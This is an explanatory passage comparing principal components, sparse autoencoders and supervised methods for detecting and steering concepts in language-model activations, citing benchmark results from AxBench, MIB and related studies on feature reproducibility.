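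### Components against other methods

Recent benchmarks compare principal components with sparse autoencoders and with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma language models, with 144 training texts per concept. The two tasks were detecting the concept in new texts and steering, which means adding a direction to the activations so that the model's answer includes the concept. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2.

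| Method | Detection (AUROC, %) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 94.2 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 69.5 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 65.2 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in words | 92.9 | 0.894 |

The component's low scores are unsurprising, because the method used only the first component, computed from texts that contained the concept. The main way those texts vary may not be the way they differ from other texts. If they all expressed the concept equally strongly, they would not vary along its direction. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept, but the first component would still match the concept only if the concept were the largest source of variation. The linear classifier was excellent at detection but slightly worse than the component at steering, so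 a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for changing the output.

The autoencoder's result depends heavily on how researchers choose its features. Wu and colleagues raised its detection score to 91.7% by using the labelled texts to pick the best feature, though this did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a more elaborate supervised procedure to select and label features. Their steering performance came close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

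*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, is closer to the projection test. It tests whether particular directions represent a particular step of a computation. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one from the units, but 30 + 47 does not. The test runs the model on the first sum but sets the activations along the chosen directions to their values from the second. If those directions represent the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

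The best method in the original comparison learned its directions from examples of such swaps. Principal components and autoencoder features generally did no better than plain hidden units. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that principal components beat autoencoders in some of these tests but generally trail simple supervised methods, and it recommends principal components for small-scale studies and as a baseline. Supervised methods, however, can find only concepts that someone has labeled.

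More flexible descriptions of activation space have since improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries using non-linear functions located the steps of a computation substantially better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into Gaussian regions, each with its own directions of variation, much like giving each cluster its own covariance. On multiple-choice questions, this method scored up to 15 points higher than sparse autoencoders, and in a Gemma model it also beat principal components.

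Principal components are more reproducible than sparse autoencoder features, because the same activations always give the same components, provided that no two have equal variances. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starts and found that, on average, about 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no match in the other. Many of these features together reconstructed the dominant first component, which different sets of features can do equally well. To avoid this, Delisle and Tan subtracted that component, trained the autoencoder on what remained and added the component back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across random starts from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.
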